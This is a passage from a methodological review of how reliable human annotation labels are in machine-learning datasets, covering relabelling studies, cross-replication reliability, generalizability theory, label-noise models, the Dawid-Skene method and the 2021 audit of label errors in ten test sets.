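| IMDB (text) | 1,310 | 0.14 | 59.0 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 275 | 0.18 | 82.5 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| QuickDraw (images) | 2,500 | 0.25 | 76.7 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2,235 | 0.29 | 79.9 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| MNIST (images) | 100 | 0.38 | 86.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
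| Caltech-256 (images) | 400 | 0.42 | 87.2 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet (images) | 5,440 | 0.47 | 71.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The team concluded that the majority verdicts had zero reliability for the three text datasets. On 20news the verdicts matched for 76.3 per cent of items, but chance would have produced 74.2 per cent. The usual large-sample formula would put Amazon and IMDB slightly above chance because they have so many items, but a reliability of 0.07 is far too low for anyone to learn much from the verdict on a particular review.

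Voting helped more on the images, but less than the Spearman-Brown formula predicts for averaging. For the five image sets other than ImageNet, the formula predicts reliabilities between 0.52 and 0.79 for the mean of five votes, while the majority votes had reliabilities of only 0.38 to 0.58. Taking a majority adds little reliability on items where the votes are close, and the two rounds also differed in ways that the formula does not account for.

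One such difference was that some of the original tasks showed workers example images for each label. Northcutt and colleagues had not published these images, and the team got varying results when it chose new ones, so the reported repetitions used none. Agreement between single workers was lower in the second round for all nine sets, falling from 0.474 to 0.224 on ImageNet. The ImageNet result therefore reflects a changed procedure as well as noise.

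The items were also unusually hard. The program had chosen them because their labels looked doubtful, so these figures do not describe the nine test sets as a whole.

For the pilot, the team recruited workers with Mechanical Turk's "masters" qualification, at least 100,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 90 per cent. Two groups of five labelled about 100 items from each set. The reliability of the majority verdicts rose in all nine sets and exceeded 0.6 in four. The team takes this as evidence that careful data collection matters more than aggregation.

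That is probably right, since agreement between single workers also rose, from 0.14 to 0.50 on IMDB. But the comparison overstates the benefit of better workers. The pilot compared two groups that the same team had recruited for the same task, whereas the main study compared rounds a year apart with different materials. The individual figures are also uncertain because each set had only 100 items. On IMDB, the pilot's majority verdicts came out less reliable than its single votes, most likely because of sampling error.

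### Separating noise from a change of annotators

When two rounds of labelling disagree, the cause may be noise within each round or a lasting difference between them. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, proposed a way to tell these apart. For each item, they pair every label from one round with every label from the other, and calculate a version of Cohen's kappa from the pairs. This cross-kappa is low if either round is noisy, even when both groups of labellers see the items the same way. They therefore apply Spearman's correction for attenuation, using the reliability within each round. A result of 1 means the rounds differ only by noise.

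They tried the method on four million judgements of facial expressions in short videos. Annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur saw the same videos in the same interface and chose from the same list of about 30 emotions.

| Emotion | Cities compared | Reliability within each city | Cross-kappa | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
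| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For awe, most of the disagreement between the cities was noise also found within each city. For contentment, annotators in Mexico City agreed with each other, as did those in Kuala Lumpur, but the two groups applied the word to different videos. More votes in either city would have made its contentment labels more reliable but no closer to the other city's.

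Kuala Lumpur's labels stood apart from those of the other two cities. The corrected value between Mexico City and Budapest was 0.85 for contentment, and Kuala Lumpur also differed sharply from both on awe and contemplation. It had the highest internal agreement of the three cities on all five emotions that Wong and colleagues discuss in detail. They attribute the differences to the annotators, because everything else stayed the same. The differences could be cultural, or they could come from how one local workforce understood an English word or the task.

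### Three to five repetitions

In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) applied cross-replication reliability and several other measures to nine datasets that annotators had labelled three to five times. Five concern the people, places and other concepts in news videos. The others contain facial expressions, product reviews, tweets about disasters and the WordSim word pairs. Within each repetition, the method measures agreement, the spread of answers for each item, and how many annotators are needed for the agreement figure to settle. It also measures how closely the aggregated labels from two repetitions are related, which Inel and colleagues call stability.

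For the news videos, agreement was low but stability was high. Fifteen annotators judged whether each concept was relevant to a video, and their agreement ranged from 0.25 to 0.44. But the share of annotators who chose each concept had a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.91 between rounds. Inel and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is intrinsic to a subjective task. The figures do not establish this, because careless mistakes would also average out over fifteen people. Given the agreement within each round, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts reliabilities of 0.83 to 0.92, almost exactly the same as the observed correlations.

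Agreement on the product reviews changed a good deal between rounds. Annotators labelled 20 reviews of fashion items as complaining about size, fit or neither, and a new group repeated the task each week for five weeks. Agreement was 0.41 in the first week and 0.20 in the fourth. The majority labels were still associated in every pair of rounds, according to a chi-square test. However, an association does not show that two sets of labels are the same, and 20 reviews is a small sample.

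The published labels could stay reliable despite such a drop in the quality of the work because each review had at least 68 annotators. For the share of votes, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.98 in the first week and 0.94 in the fourth. With three annotators per review, as in an ordinary dataset, the same drop would have lowered it from 0.68 to 0.43.

Some labels also changed over time. The two recent rounds of WordSim had a rank correlation of 0.95 with each other but only 0.87 and 0.84 with the original. The original annotators rated "Maradona" and "football" as closely related, and "Arafat" and "peace" too, but annotators twenty years later rated both pairs much lower. The new annotators had different associations, so the lower ratings don't mean the original ones were wrong.

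### Replications from 2025 and 2026

Researchers who build search engines have relabelled their test collections since the 1960s. Annotators often disagreed about which documents were relevant to a query, but the new labels hardly changed the ranking of the search systems. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, checked whether this still holds for a popular collection from 2019. The collection has 43 queries and four grades of relevance, and unlike older collections it does not describe what the searcher wanted. For example, the query "dog day afternoon meaning" could refer to a phrase or a film.

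Eight academics relabelled the passages, with two academics for each query. Their agreement with the original labels, measured by kappa, was between 0.11 and 0.19 on the four grades and about 0.3 when the grades were reduced to relevant or not. The ranking of systems was still largely stable, with about 94 per cent of pairs of systems staying in the same order.

The exceptions were mostly systems that used large language models or learned from them, and some of these fell in the ranking under the new labels. Parry and colleagues suspect that some systems have become fitted to one interpretation of the queries after years of development against one set of labels. They also scored the new annotators' judgements against the original labels, as if the judgements were a search engine's results. The best combination of judgements reached 0.81, where 1 is perfect, and leading systems already reach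 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scores well above 0.81 may have learned the original annotators' preferences instead of becoming better at search.

Repetitions of human evaluations of language systems have had very mixed results. The published figure in these evaluations is usually a system's average over many judgements. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repetitions by partner laboratories. In one, four sources of summaries ranked in the same order as before, with nearly the same scores. In another, evaluators rated questions and answers about children's stories on a five-point scale. Their ratings were almost a point lower on average than in the original evaluation, but they ranked the three sources in the same order.

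A third repetition completely failed to reproduce the original result. In each study, two evaluators checked whether definitions of scientific terms contained errors. In the original, at least one evaluator found an error in 38, 52 and 86 per cent of the definitions from three systems. In the repetition, the figure was 78 per cent for all three. With only two evaluators, the result can depend on how strict one of them is.

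Some recent projects compare a dataset's old labels with newly collected ones. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) does this for a task in which people judge whether an image supports a statement ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). The majority of five new labels matched the original label for 83 per cent of the "contradiction" items, 69 per cent of the "entailment" items and 71 per cent of the "neutral" items. These figures compare the new majority with the original dataset's single label for each item, so they don't measure how often a second majority of five would agree with the first.

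When the new labels differ from the original ones, someone has to decide which are better. For *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026), a dataset of emotions that images evoke, researchers asked 50 further annotators per image to choose between the two sets. About 65 per cent chose the new labels and 38 per cent the original ones, which adds up to slightly more than 100. But these annotators had passed the project's qualification test, so they may have shared the outlook of the people who made the new labels.

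### Splitting one round in half

Dataset builders who cannot run a second round of labelling can instead randomly split each item's existing labels into two halves, aggregate each half separately, and check whether the results match. They repeat this with many random splits and average the agreement.

In *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) used such a check on nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages. Annotators rated the strength of emotions such as anger and joy in each text from 0 to 3. Over 1,000 random splits, the two halves put a text in the same class more than 60 per cent of the time, and Muhammad and colleagues conclude that their labels are reliable.

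That conclusion needs more support, because the percentage is not corrected for chance. If 80 per cent of texts contain no anger, two unrelated halves would still match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The definition of a match is also unclear, because the appendix describes scores in neighbouring classes as matching, but its formula counts only scores in the same class. Readers would need to settle this before comparing these percentages with another dataset's.

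The number of labels per text also limits the check. Fifteen of the 28 languages had exactly three annotators per text, so one "half" was a single label and the other was a pair. Because each half contains fewer labels than the whole, comparing halves normally understates the reliability of the whole. When labels are averaged, the Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this.

Both halves also come from the same round, so they share the instructions, the date and the pool of annotators. A split-half check of the facial expression labels from Kuala Lumpur would therefore have shown good reliability for contentment without revealing the disagreement with the labels from Mexico City.

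### Flaws that survive repetition

Repeating the labelling with new people can show whether the labels depend on who assigned them, but if the instructions stay the same, any flaw in them is repeated too. If the guidelines for a toxicity dataset tell annotators to mark every comment that contains a swear word, both rounds will mark friendly jokes that contain one as toxic, and the labels will look highly reliable. *Data Annotation as Measurement* reports that annotation tasks for AI often lack a clear definition of the concept they are meant to capture, so this problem is unlikely to be rare.

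Majority voting makes a mistake more consistent when most annotators share it. If 90 per cent of annotators would give an item the wrong label, a majority of five will be wrong 99 per cent of the time, and so will a second majority of five. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) identifies conditions under which majority voting is the best possible method for yes-or-no labels, but notes that it fails to recover the true labels once incorrect ones dominate. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agree more with the majority of three human coders than with the individual coders, as we would expect if voting removes noise. But a model and a majority can share a mistake, so their agreement does not show that a label is correct.

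To find flaws in the instructions, researchers have to change something deliberately, such as the wording of the guidelines. They can then repeat the labelling and calculate the cross-replication reliability between the two versions. A low value would show that the labels depend on the wording, but not which wording is better. Wong and colleagues also suggest having trusted annotators, such as doctors or linguists, relabel a random sample of the items. If the crowd and the experts each agree among themselves but not with each other, the instructions are one of the first things to check.

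## Splitting the variance between items, annotators and occasions

Classical test theory puts an annotator's changes of mind and the lasting differences between annotators into a single error term. Generalizability theory divides that term into several, so researchers can estimate how much error comes from each source and decide which one to reduce.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam developed generalizability theory in the early 1960s. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, applied it to measurements that vary in two ways at once. The defining account is a 1972 book that the three wrote with Harinder Nanda. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, traces the calculations to analysis of variance, an older method for dividing variance by source.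 Brennan considers the conceptual part of the theory more distinctive, because researchers have to state which conditions they want their results to generalize over.

### Seven components

Suppose that every annotator rates every chatbot answer on every occasion. The variance of the ratings is then the sum of seven variance components:

Var(*X*) = V(item) + V(annotator) + V(occasion) + V(item × annotator) + V(item × occasion) + V(annotator × occasion) + V(residual)

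An answer's average rating over all annotators and occasions is its universe score, which replaces the true score of classical theory. The item component measures how much universe scores differ between answers. The annotator component is large if some annotators are stricter than others, and the occasion component is large if everyone rates lower on some days.

The other components describe combinations of items, annotators and occasions. An annotator may always like one answer more than their general leniency would predict (item × annotator). A news story may make one answer look outdated to everybody that day (item × occasion), or one person may be in a bad mood and mark everything down (annotator × occasion). The residual is what remains, such as a slip on a single answer. Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* notes that it also contains every source of error that the model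 leaves out.

Researchers estimate the components by subtraction. If the same three annotators each rate every answer once, the variance of the answers' averages contains the item component plus a third of the residual. If that variance is 1.4 and the residual is 0.9, the item component is 1.4 − 0.9/3 = 1.1. In small samples the subtraction can give a negative number, which researchers usually replace with zero.

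Which components count as error depends on how someone will use the ratings, as with the consistency and absolute agreement versions of the intraclass correlation. For ranking answers, the relative error includes only the three terms that combine items with something else: item × annotator, item × occasion and the residual. For comparing ratings with a fixed cutoff, the absolute error includes all six terms other than the item component. Each kind of error has its own coefficient:

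relative coefficient = V(item)/(V(item) + relative error)

absolute coefficient = V(item)/(V(item) + absolute error)

Brennan calls the first the generalizability coefficient and the second the index of dependability.

### What more annotators can reduce

Averaging over annotators divides every variance component that involves annotators by the number of annotators, and averaging over occasions divides every component that involves occasions by the number of occasions. The table covers the narrower set of chatbot answers, which had a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 1. Its first column gives an assumed split of that error variance.

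| Source of variance | 1 annotator, 1 occasion | 10 annotators, 1 occasion | 5 annotators, 2 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Annotator | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Occasion | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Item × annotator | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Item × occasion | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Annotator × occasion | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Residual | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Relative coefficient | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
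| Absolute coefficient | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Using ten annotators on the same day does not reduce the occasion or item × occasion terms. Even an unlimited number of annotators would only raise the coefficients to 0.87 and 0.80, and five annotators reach the same values by working on two days. Starting from 0.50, the Spearman-Brown formula would predict 0.91 for ten ratings, because it assumes that every part of the error shrinks as ratings are added.

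Brennan describes a Californian science test in which students did five practical tasks and three raters scored each one. The raters hardly differed, but students who did well on one task often did badly on another. The student × task variance component was 0.493, compared with 0.298 for students. Using two raters instead of one raised the relative coefficient only from 0.70 to 0.72, whereas the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.82. Ten tasks with one rater gave an absolute coefficient of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for five tasks with three raters, and required a third fewer scores.

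*Identifying Sources of Disagreement* (Bayerl and Paul, 2007) recommended generalizability theory to language researchers and reanalysed an older study of phonetic transcription as an example. Differences between the four teams of transcribers explained only 0.4 per cent of the variance in agreement, so replacing a team would have done little to improve it. The level of detail explained 34 per cent and the type of consonant 26 per cent. Agreement was 89 per cent for broad transcriptions and 64 per cent for detailed ones, so Bayerl and Paul suggested less detail and extra training on the difficult consonants. However, they analysed percentages of agreement, not the transcriptions themselves, so the small team component means that the teams had similar levels of agreement, though their transcription habits could still have differed.

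### Lasting views and momentary slips

If an annotator gives a joke an unusually high rating, we cannot tell from that rating alone whether the annotator finds the joke funnier than other people do or clicked the wrong button. Likewise, when each annotator in a dataset labels each item only once, no calculation can separate item × annotator from the residual. In the worked example, researchers who collected labels on only one day would get a combined term of 0.50 and could not tell that half of it was lasting. They would also count item × occasion as part of the difference between items, because they would have no answers from another day to compare. The relative coefficient would be 1.15/1.65 = 0.70 instead of 0.61.

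Riezler and Hagmann (2021), in *Validity, Reliability, and Significance*, analyse an experiment in which ten people assessed machine translations of five sentences, three times each. In one version of the task they marked the incorrect words, and in the other they corrected the translation. A sentence's score was the share of its words that a person marked or changed.

| Source of variance | Marking errors (%) | Correcting the translation (%) |
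|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 12.0 | 60.4 |
| Rater | 14.2 | 1.7 |
| Sentence × rater | 16.1 | 23.7 |
| Rater × repetition | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Residual | 57.6 | 13.4 |

Without the repetitions, the sentence × rater and residual rows would have merged into 74 per cent for marking and 37 per cent for correcting. This would have hidden that more than three-quarters of the marking figure is noise, which a person's own second attempt would not reproduce, while almost two-thirds of the correcting figure is lasting. In correcting, particular people keep changing particular sentences more than others do.

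Riezler and Hagmann summarize such results in a reliability coefficient, a flexible version of the absolute coefficient. It is the variance between sentences divided by the sum of that variance and the model's other variance components, each first divided by the number of raters, repetitions or both. They estimate the components with a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that treats the sentences and raters as random draws from larger populations. This model handles missing labels better than the older methods do. Riezler and Hagmann prefer this approach to kappa and alpha, which don't show why agreement is high or low.

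A single assessment has a reliability of 0.12 for marking and 0.60 for correcting. If two raters each correct a sentence twice, the reliability of correcting rises to 0.79. For marking, Riezler and Hagmann estimate that reaching 0.80 would take ten to twelve raters and three to five repetitions, but the variance components they published give only 0.78 for twelve raters and five repetitions. All these figures are very rough, because five sentences are far too few to estimate the variance between sentences well.

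### VariErr: 500 items and a second look

Chew, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter applied a similar model to categorical labels in 2026. They used the dataset from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which was built to separate mistakes from legitimate differences of interpretation. Its 500 items are pairs of English sentences for the textual entailment task, with the labels "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". The items all came from a collection of sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

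Weber-Genzel and colleagues used four annotators (three master's students and the paper's first author), who could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later (Chew and colleagues say two months), the same four judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw all 1,933 label-explanation pairs, including their own, without the annotators' names. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if the annotators who gave it rejected all their own explanations for it.

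Annotators upheld 89 per cent of their own explanations. Krippendorff's alpha for the labels rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators removed the labels of their own that they rejected, and to 0.69 when only labels accepted by at least two of the other three annotators remained. Some of the second rise is automatic, since when most of the other annotators reject a label, they usually did not choose it themselves. But items still had an average of 1.5 different labels after annotators removed their own mistakes, down from 1.8.

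One item shows how hard it can be to tell whether a label is an error. In the first sentence, a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and in the second, preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, but all four later rejected the explanation. Two chose neutral because the text gives no maximum price, and all four accepted that explanation. The fourth chose contradiction but rejected it in the second round, although two of the other three thought the explanation made sense. The contradiction label is an error under the dataset's rule, but a vote among the other three would have kept it.

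### What counts as an error changes the result

Chew and colleagues divide an annotator's departure from the true label into the item's difficulty, the annotator's general tendencies and situational noise. In their extension to tasks such as identifying hate speech, each annotator's true label combines a shared reading and a personal deviation:

*μ*(*ij*) = *μ*(*j*) + *δ*(*ij*)

Here *i* is the annotator and *j* is the item. The deviation *δ* is a lasting difference specific to one annotator and one item, so it corresponds to the item × annotator interaction in generalizability theory.

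Labels are categories, so the model predicts the probability of an error instead of a score. It adds the effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of an error to the probability of no error. Chew and colleagues fitted this model twice, using a different definition of error each time, and fitted a third model to all the second-round judgements. The table gives the standard deviation of each effect.

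| Source of variation | Label departs from consensus | Annotator rejects own label | Judge accepts a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Annotator who gave the label | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Trial | 0.22 | not included | not included |
| Annotator who judged it | not included | same person | 1.08 |
| Pair of labeller and judge | not included | not included | 0.48 |

In the first column, the consensus is the label with the most favourable judgements in the second round. A typical annotator departs from it on a typical item about 18 per cent of the time. This rate rises to 32 per cent for an item one standard deviation harder than average and falls to 10 per cent for an item one standard deviation easier. For annotators one standard deviation either side of average, the rate ranges only from 14 to 23 per cent, so under this definition it varies more between items than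 between annotators.

The "trials" in this model are two ways of coding the same label as right or wrong, rather than repeated labels. Chew and colleagues coded each label once by comparing it with the consensus, and once by also considering whether the annotator who gave it still accepted the explanation. The figure of 0.22 therefore reflects a difference between coding rules, and is little evidence of how often a tired or distracted annotator would change a label.

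Most of the variation also lies outside the three named sources. In this kind of model, the chance element in a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of about 3.29. The item variance is 0.74², or 0.55, about 14 per cent of the total, and annotators account for about 2 per cent. The unexplained part is much larger than either and mixes momentary slips with lasting views about particular items, though Chew and colleagues are right that errors are not purely random.

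Chew and colleagues then replaced the item effect with measurable features of the text, such as sentence length and shared words, which explained almost nothing. An "ambiguity" variable explained far more, and the odds of error were nine times higher on ambiguous items. But an item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, which itself makes departures from any single consensus more likely. They therefore treat the variable as a description of where errors cluster, not as their cause.

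The pattern reverses in the second column, where an error means that annotators rejected their own explanation. The rejection rate hardly varies between items but varies a great deal between annotators. It is about 7 per cent for a typical annotator, 2 per cent for one a standard deviation below average and 21 per cent for one a standard deviation above. Chew and colleagues conclude that, from this point of view, disagreement comes mainly from stable tendencies of the annotators.

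In the third column, the model separates the person who gave a label from the person who judged it, and the labeller has little effect (0.13) compared with the judge (1.08). So an annotator who rejects many of their own explanations may be a strict judge who rejects many of everyone's. The 1.19 in the second column could reflect strictness in the second round, or carelessness or unusual views in the first.

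### A test for shared or individual truth

Chew and colleagues designed the third model to diagnose whether annotators are all trying to measure the same thing. If they are, some items will confuse everyone, and the item variance should be much larger than the rest. If each annotator has their own truth, most of the variance should come from labellers and from labeller-judge pairs, because people who read sentences alike would accept each other's labels.

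They interpret the result as favouring individual truth, citing the variation between judges and between pairs. However, it fits neither of their profiles. The item variance is 0.94, the pair variance is only 0.23, and the labeller variance is close to zero. The large judge variance is evidence against a purely shared truth, but people can differ in how strictly they judge explanations without differing in how they read the sentences. In four of the sixteen pairs, annotators judge their own labels, so a general tendency to approve of one's own work would also raise the pair variance.

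Four annotators are too few for firm conclusions about how much annotators vary. Even if we knew each person's tendency exactly, a standard deviation of 1.19 among four people would be compatible with a population standard deviation from about 0.7 to 4.4. For the 0.30 in the first column, the range is about 0.2 to 1.1. The estimate of item variance is much more precise because it uses 500 items.

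More annotators would not solve the other problem, which is that the second round asked about explanations, whereas the relabelling experiments had people label items again from scratch. Someone may reject a clumsy explanation but still believe in the label, or may change their mind after reading a colleague's argument. The data therefore cannot separate *δ*, the lasting personal reading of an item, from momentary noise. Chew and colleagues use the pair effect as evidence of such readings, but it only measures how often one person accepts another's labels on average. They acknowledge that shared training or a shared shortcut could produce the same pattern, and describe their diagnostic as evidence towards human label variation, not proof of it.

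### Is lasting disagreement error or signal?

Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, argues that much of the disagreement between annotators is information, whereas dataset builders who publish a majority vote treat all of it as something to remove. Plank accepts a single label for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird, but not for whether a comment is toxic, and cites a study that found plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of its sentence-inference data. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty had argued in 2015 that annotators' labels reflect a range of reasonable interpretations. Plank describes separating such variation from annotators' mistakes as an open challenge.

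In generalizability theory, the dispute is about whether the item × annotator component counts as error. It does if the annotators represent a larger pool and the aim is a label for the item. If the aim is to record how these particular annotators see each item, the annotators are "fixed", and Brennan's formulas move the component from the error to the universe score. In the worked example, the same ratings give a relative coefficient for a single rating of 1/1.65 = 0.61 in the first case and 1.25/1.65 = 0.76 in the second.

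If the lasting differences grow, the two coefficients move in opposite directions. Raising the item × annotator variance from 0.25 to 0.75 lowers the first coefficient to 0.47, because one person's rating predicts everyone else's less accurately. It raises the second to 0.81, because each person's view is easier to detect. Brennan, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, uses this effect to explain how a procedure can become more reliable in a narrow sense but less valid for a broader purpose.

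Treating the component as error assumes that each item has one right answer for everyone who will use the labels, and that annotators' lasting deviations cancel out across the pool. A mistake that most annotators share does not cancel out, so it counts towards the item component, as it does towards the classical true score.

Treating the component as signal requires repeated labels to show that the differences last, and a reason to think they are defensible, which repetition cannot supply. The fixed annotators also have to matter in their own right. Four people's readings of 500 sentence pairs may be very stable without representing anybody else's, so a developer who wants to serve different groups of users still needs many annotators from each group.

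VariErr offers some support for both sides. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how many favourable judgements they had received from annotators other than those who assigned them. Of the 100 labels with the least support, 47 had been rejected by the same annotators who assigned them, compared with about 15 expected from a random order. Other people can therefore detect some of the mistakes, as we would expect if some labels are simply wrong. But when the researchers ranked the labels by how many of 100 earlier crowdworkers had chosen them, only 35 of the least popular 100 were errors by this standard. The annotators who assigned the other 65 still defended them, so a majority vote would have discarded many labels that someone could justify after a second look.

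Plank asks dataset builders to publish each annotator's labels instead of only the aggregate. This is sensible whichever side is right, because anyone can calculate a majority vote from individual labels but not the reverse. To find out how much of the disagreement lasts, the builders would also have to ask each annotator to relabel some items, after a long enough gap and without seeing anyone's explanations.

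## Audits of published labels for errors

Repeating the labelling shows how much labels vary, but not how many are wrong. To find that out, auditors compare published labels with reference labels, which may come from experts, from a group that settles its disagreements by discussion, or from an outside record such as the textbook behind an exam question. The error rate is the share of published labels that differ from the reference. It includes both momentary slips and mistakes that would recur in every repetition, so it does not measure reliability.

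### Two datasets with the same error rate

Suppose two datasets contain yes-or-no labels, "yes" is correct for half the items in each, and 10 per cent of the labels in each are wrong. In the first dataset, the errors are random, and every label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. In the second, the errors are fixed, and annotators always mislabel the same 10 per cent of items, half of which should be labelled "yes", and always label the rest correctly.

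| | Random errors | Fixed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 10% | 10% |
| Labels that change in a second round | 18% | 0% |
| Reliability of one label | 0.64 | 1 |
| Wrong labels after a majority vote of three | 2.8% | 10% |

The random errors are the same as in the earlier example, where half the items had a 0.9 probability of a "yes" and the other half 0.1, so a majority vote of three labels is again wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. With fixed errors, the three labels for an item are always identical, so a majority vote gives the same label as any one of them.

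An auditor who checked one label per item would report 10 per cent for both datasets. Repeating the labelling as well would tell them apart. If the label for an item is wrong with probability *e*, then *e* = *e*(1 − *e*) + *e*². The term *e*(1 − *e*) is the variance of the label, which is half the rate at which two repetitions disagree. The term *e*² is the squared bias, because the average label, coded as 0 or 1, lies *e* away from the correct value. Averaged over all items,

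error rate = half the disagreement rate + average squared bias.

This gives 0.09 + 0.01 for the dataset with random errors and 0 + 0.10 for the one with fixed errors. The owner of the first should buy more votes per item. Extra votes would waste money on the second, which needs better instructions or more knowledgeable annotators.

### Models of label noise

The usual models of label noise differ in what the chance of an error depends on. Under uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, every label has the same probability of being wrong, and each wrong category is equally likely.

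Under class-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the correct category. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of a tiger, which people are more likely to mislabel "cheetah" than "CD player". This kind of noise is described by a table of probabilities with a row for each correct category and a column for each recorded one.

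Under item-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label also varies between items of the same category. A tiger half hidden in grass is easier to mislabel than one in plain view. The dataset with fixed errors is an extreme case, where each item's chance is either zero or one.

One label per item is not enough to tell which model of label error is right. If 10 per cent of tigers are labelled "cheetah", every tiger may have had a 10 per cent chance of getting that label, or one tiger in ten may look like a cheetah to everybody. A majority vote among several labels per tiger would correct most of the errors in the first case but none in the second.

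### Estimating error rates without a reference

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each annotator's error rates when nobody knows the correct labels. They had medical records in mind, where several clinicians may write down different answers for the same patient. For yes-or-no labels the method works as follows:

1. Guess each item's correct label from the votes. If two of three annotators say "yes", the item starts with a two-thirds probability of being a "yes".
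2. Treat these probabilities as correct. Calculate how common "yes" items are, and how often each annotator mislabels "yes" items and "no" items.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose step 2 gives annotator A an error rate of 5 per cent and B and C error rates of 40 per cent, and that half the items are "yes". A says "yes" to an item, while B and C say "no". If "yes" is correct, the probability of these votes is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If "no" is correct, it is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that "yes" is correct is therefore 0.152/(0.152 + 0.018), or 0.89, so the method labels the item "yes" even though the majority said "no".

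Estimating annotators' error rates from their votes alone requires at least three annotators. Two annotators can produce four combinations of "yes" and "no" votes, and the frequencies of these combinations give only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns (the share of "yes" items and two error rates per annotator). With three annotators, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

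The method assumes that every item has one correct label and that noise is class-dependent, meaning no item is harder to label than another of the same class. It also assumes that annotators err independently and are right more often than wrong. Without the last assumption, the method would fit the votes equally well with every inferred label reversed.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because hard items tend to mislead several people at once. On the dataset with fixed errors, all annotators agree on every item, so the method would estimate an error rate of zero. If two of three annotators misread the instructions in the same way, their labels agree, and the method may count the careful annotator's correct labels as errors. Reference labels for even a small random sample of items would expose both problems.

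### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

Northcutt and colleagues examined ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. One of them, QuickDraw, contains 50 million drawings, so they could not pay people to check everything. Instead, a program compared each label with the prediction of a model that had not trained on that item. It estimated how often each category was mistaken for each other one, and flagged about as many items as the estimate implied were mislabeled. Crowdworkers then judged the flagged items, or a sample of them for the two largest datasets. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker later repeated these votes.

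On average across the datasets, the workers rejected the published label for 51 per cent of the flagged items, and the resulting error rate was 3.3 per cent.

| Test set | Error rate (%) | Share of errors where a majority chose the program's label (%) | Share of errors with no majority for any answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15 | 67 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 33 | 59 |
| 20news | 1.09 | 27 | 52 |
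| AudioSet | 1.35 | not given | not given |
| Caltech-256 | 1.54 | 48 | 22 |
| IMDB | 2.90 | 24 | 76 |
| Amazon | 3.90 | 41 | 59 |
| ImageNet | 5.83 | 49 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.85 | 54 | 36 |
| QuickDraw | 10.12 | 56 | 30 |

The last column matters because a label without majority support counted as an error even if the workers could not agree on another label. For the IMDB film reviews, counting only the cases where a majority chose the other label would cut the error rate from 2.9 to 0.7 per cent. Even that figure is doubtful, because a second round of votes agreed with the first only slightly more often than expected by chance.

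The program also missed many errors. Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 1,934 ImageNet photographs, about half of them flagged and half not. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with the workers' 5, and rejected 41 per cent of the flagged labels and 16 per cent of the unflagged ones. Because the program had left 89 per cent of ImageNet unflagged, counting the errors it missed raises the estimated error rate from 6 to nearly 20 per cent.

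Much of that rise depends on what counts as an error. The experts' total includes photographs that show both the labelled object and the one the program suggested. Without these photographs, the experts' figures imply that about 9 per cent of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

### Random samples and copying mistakes

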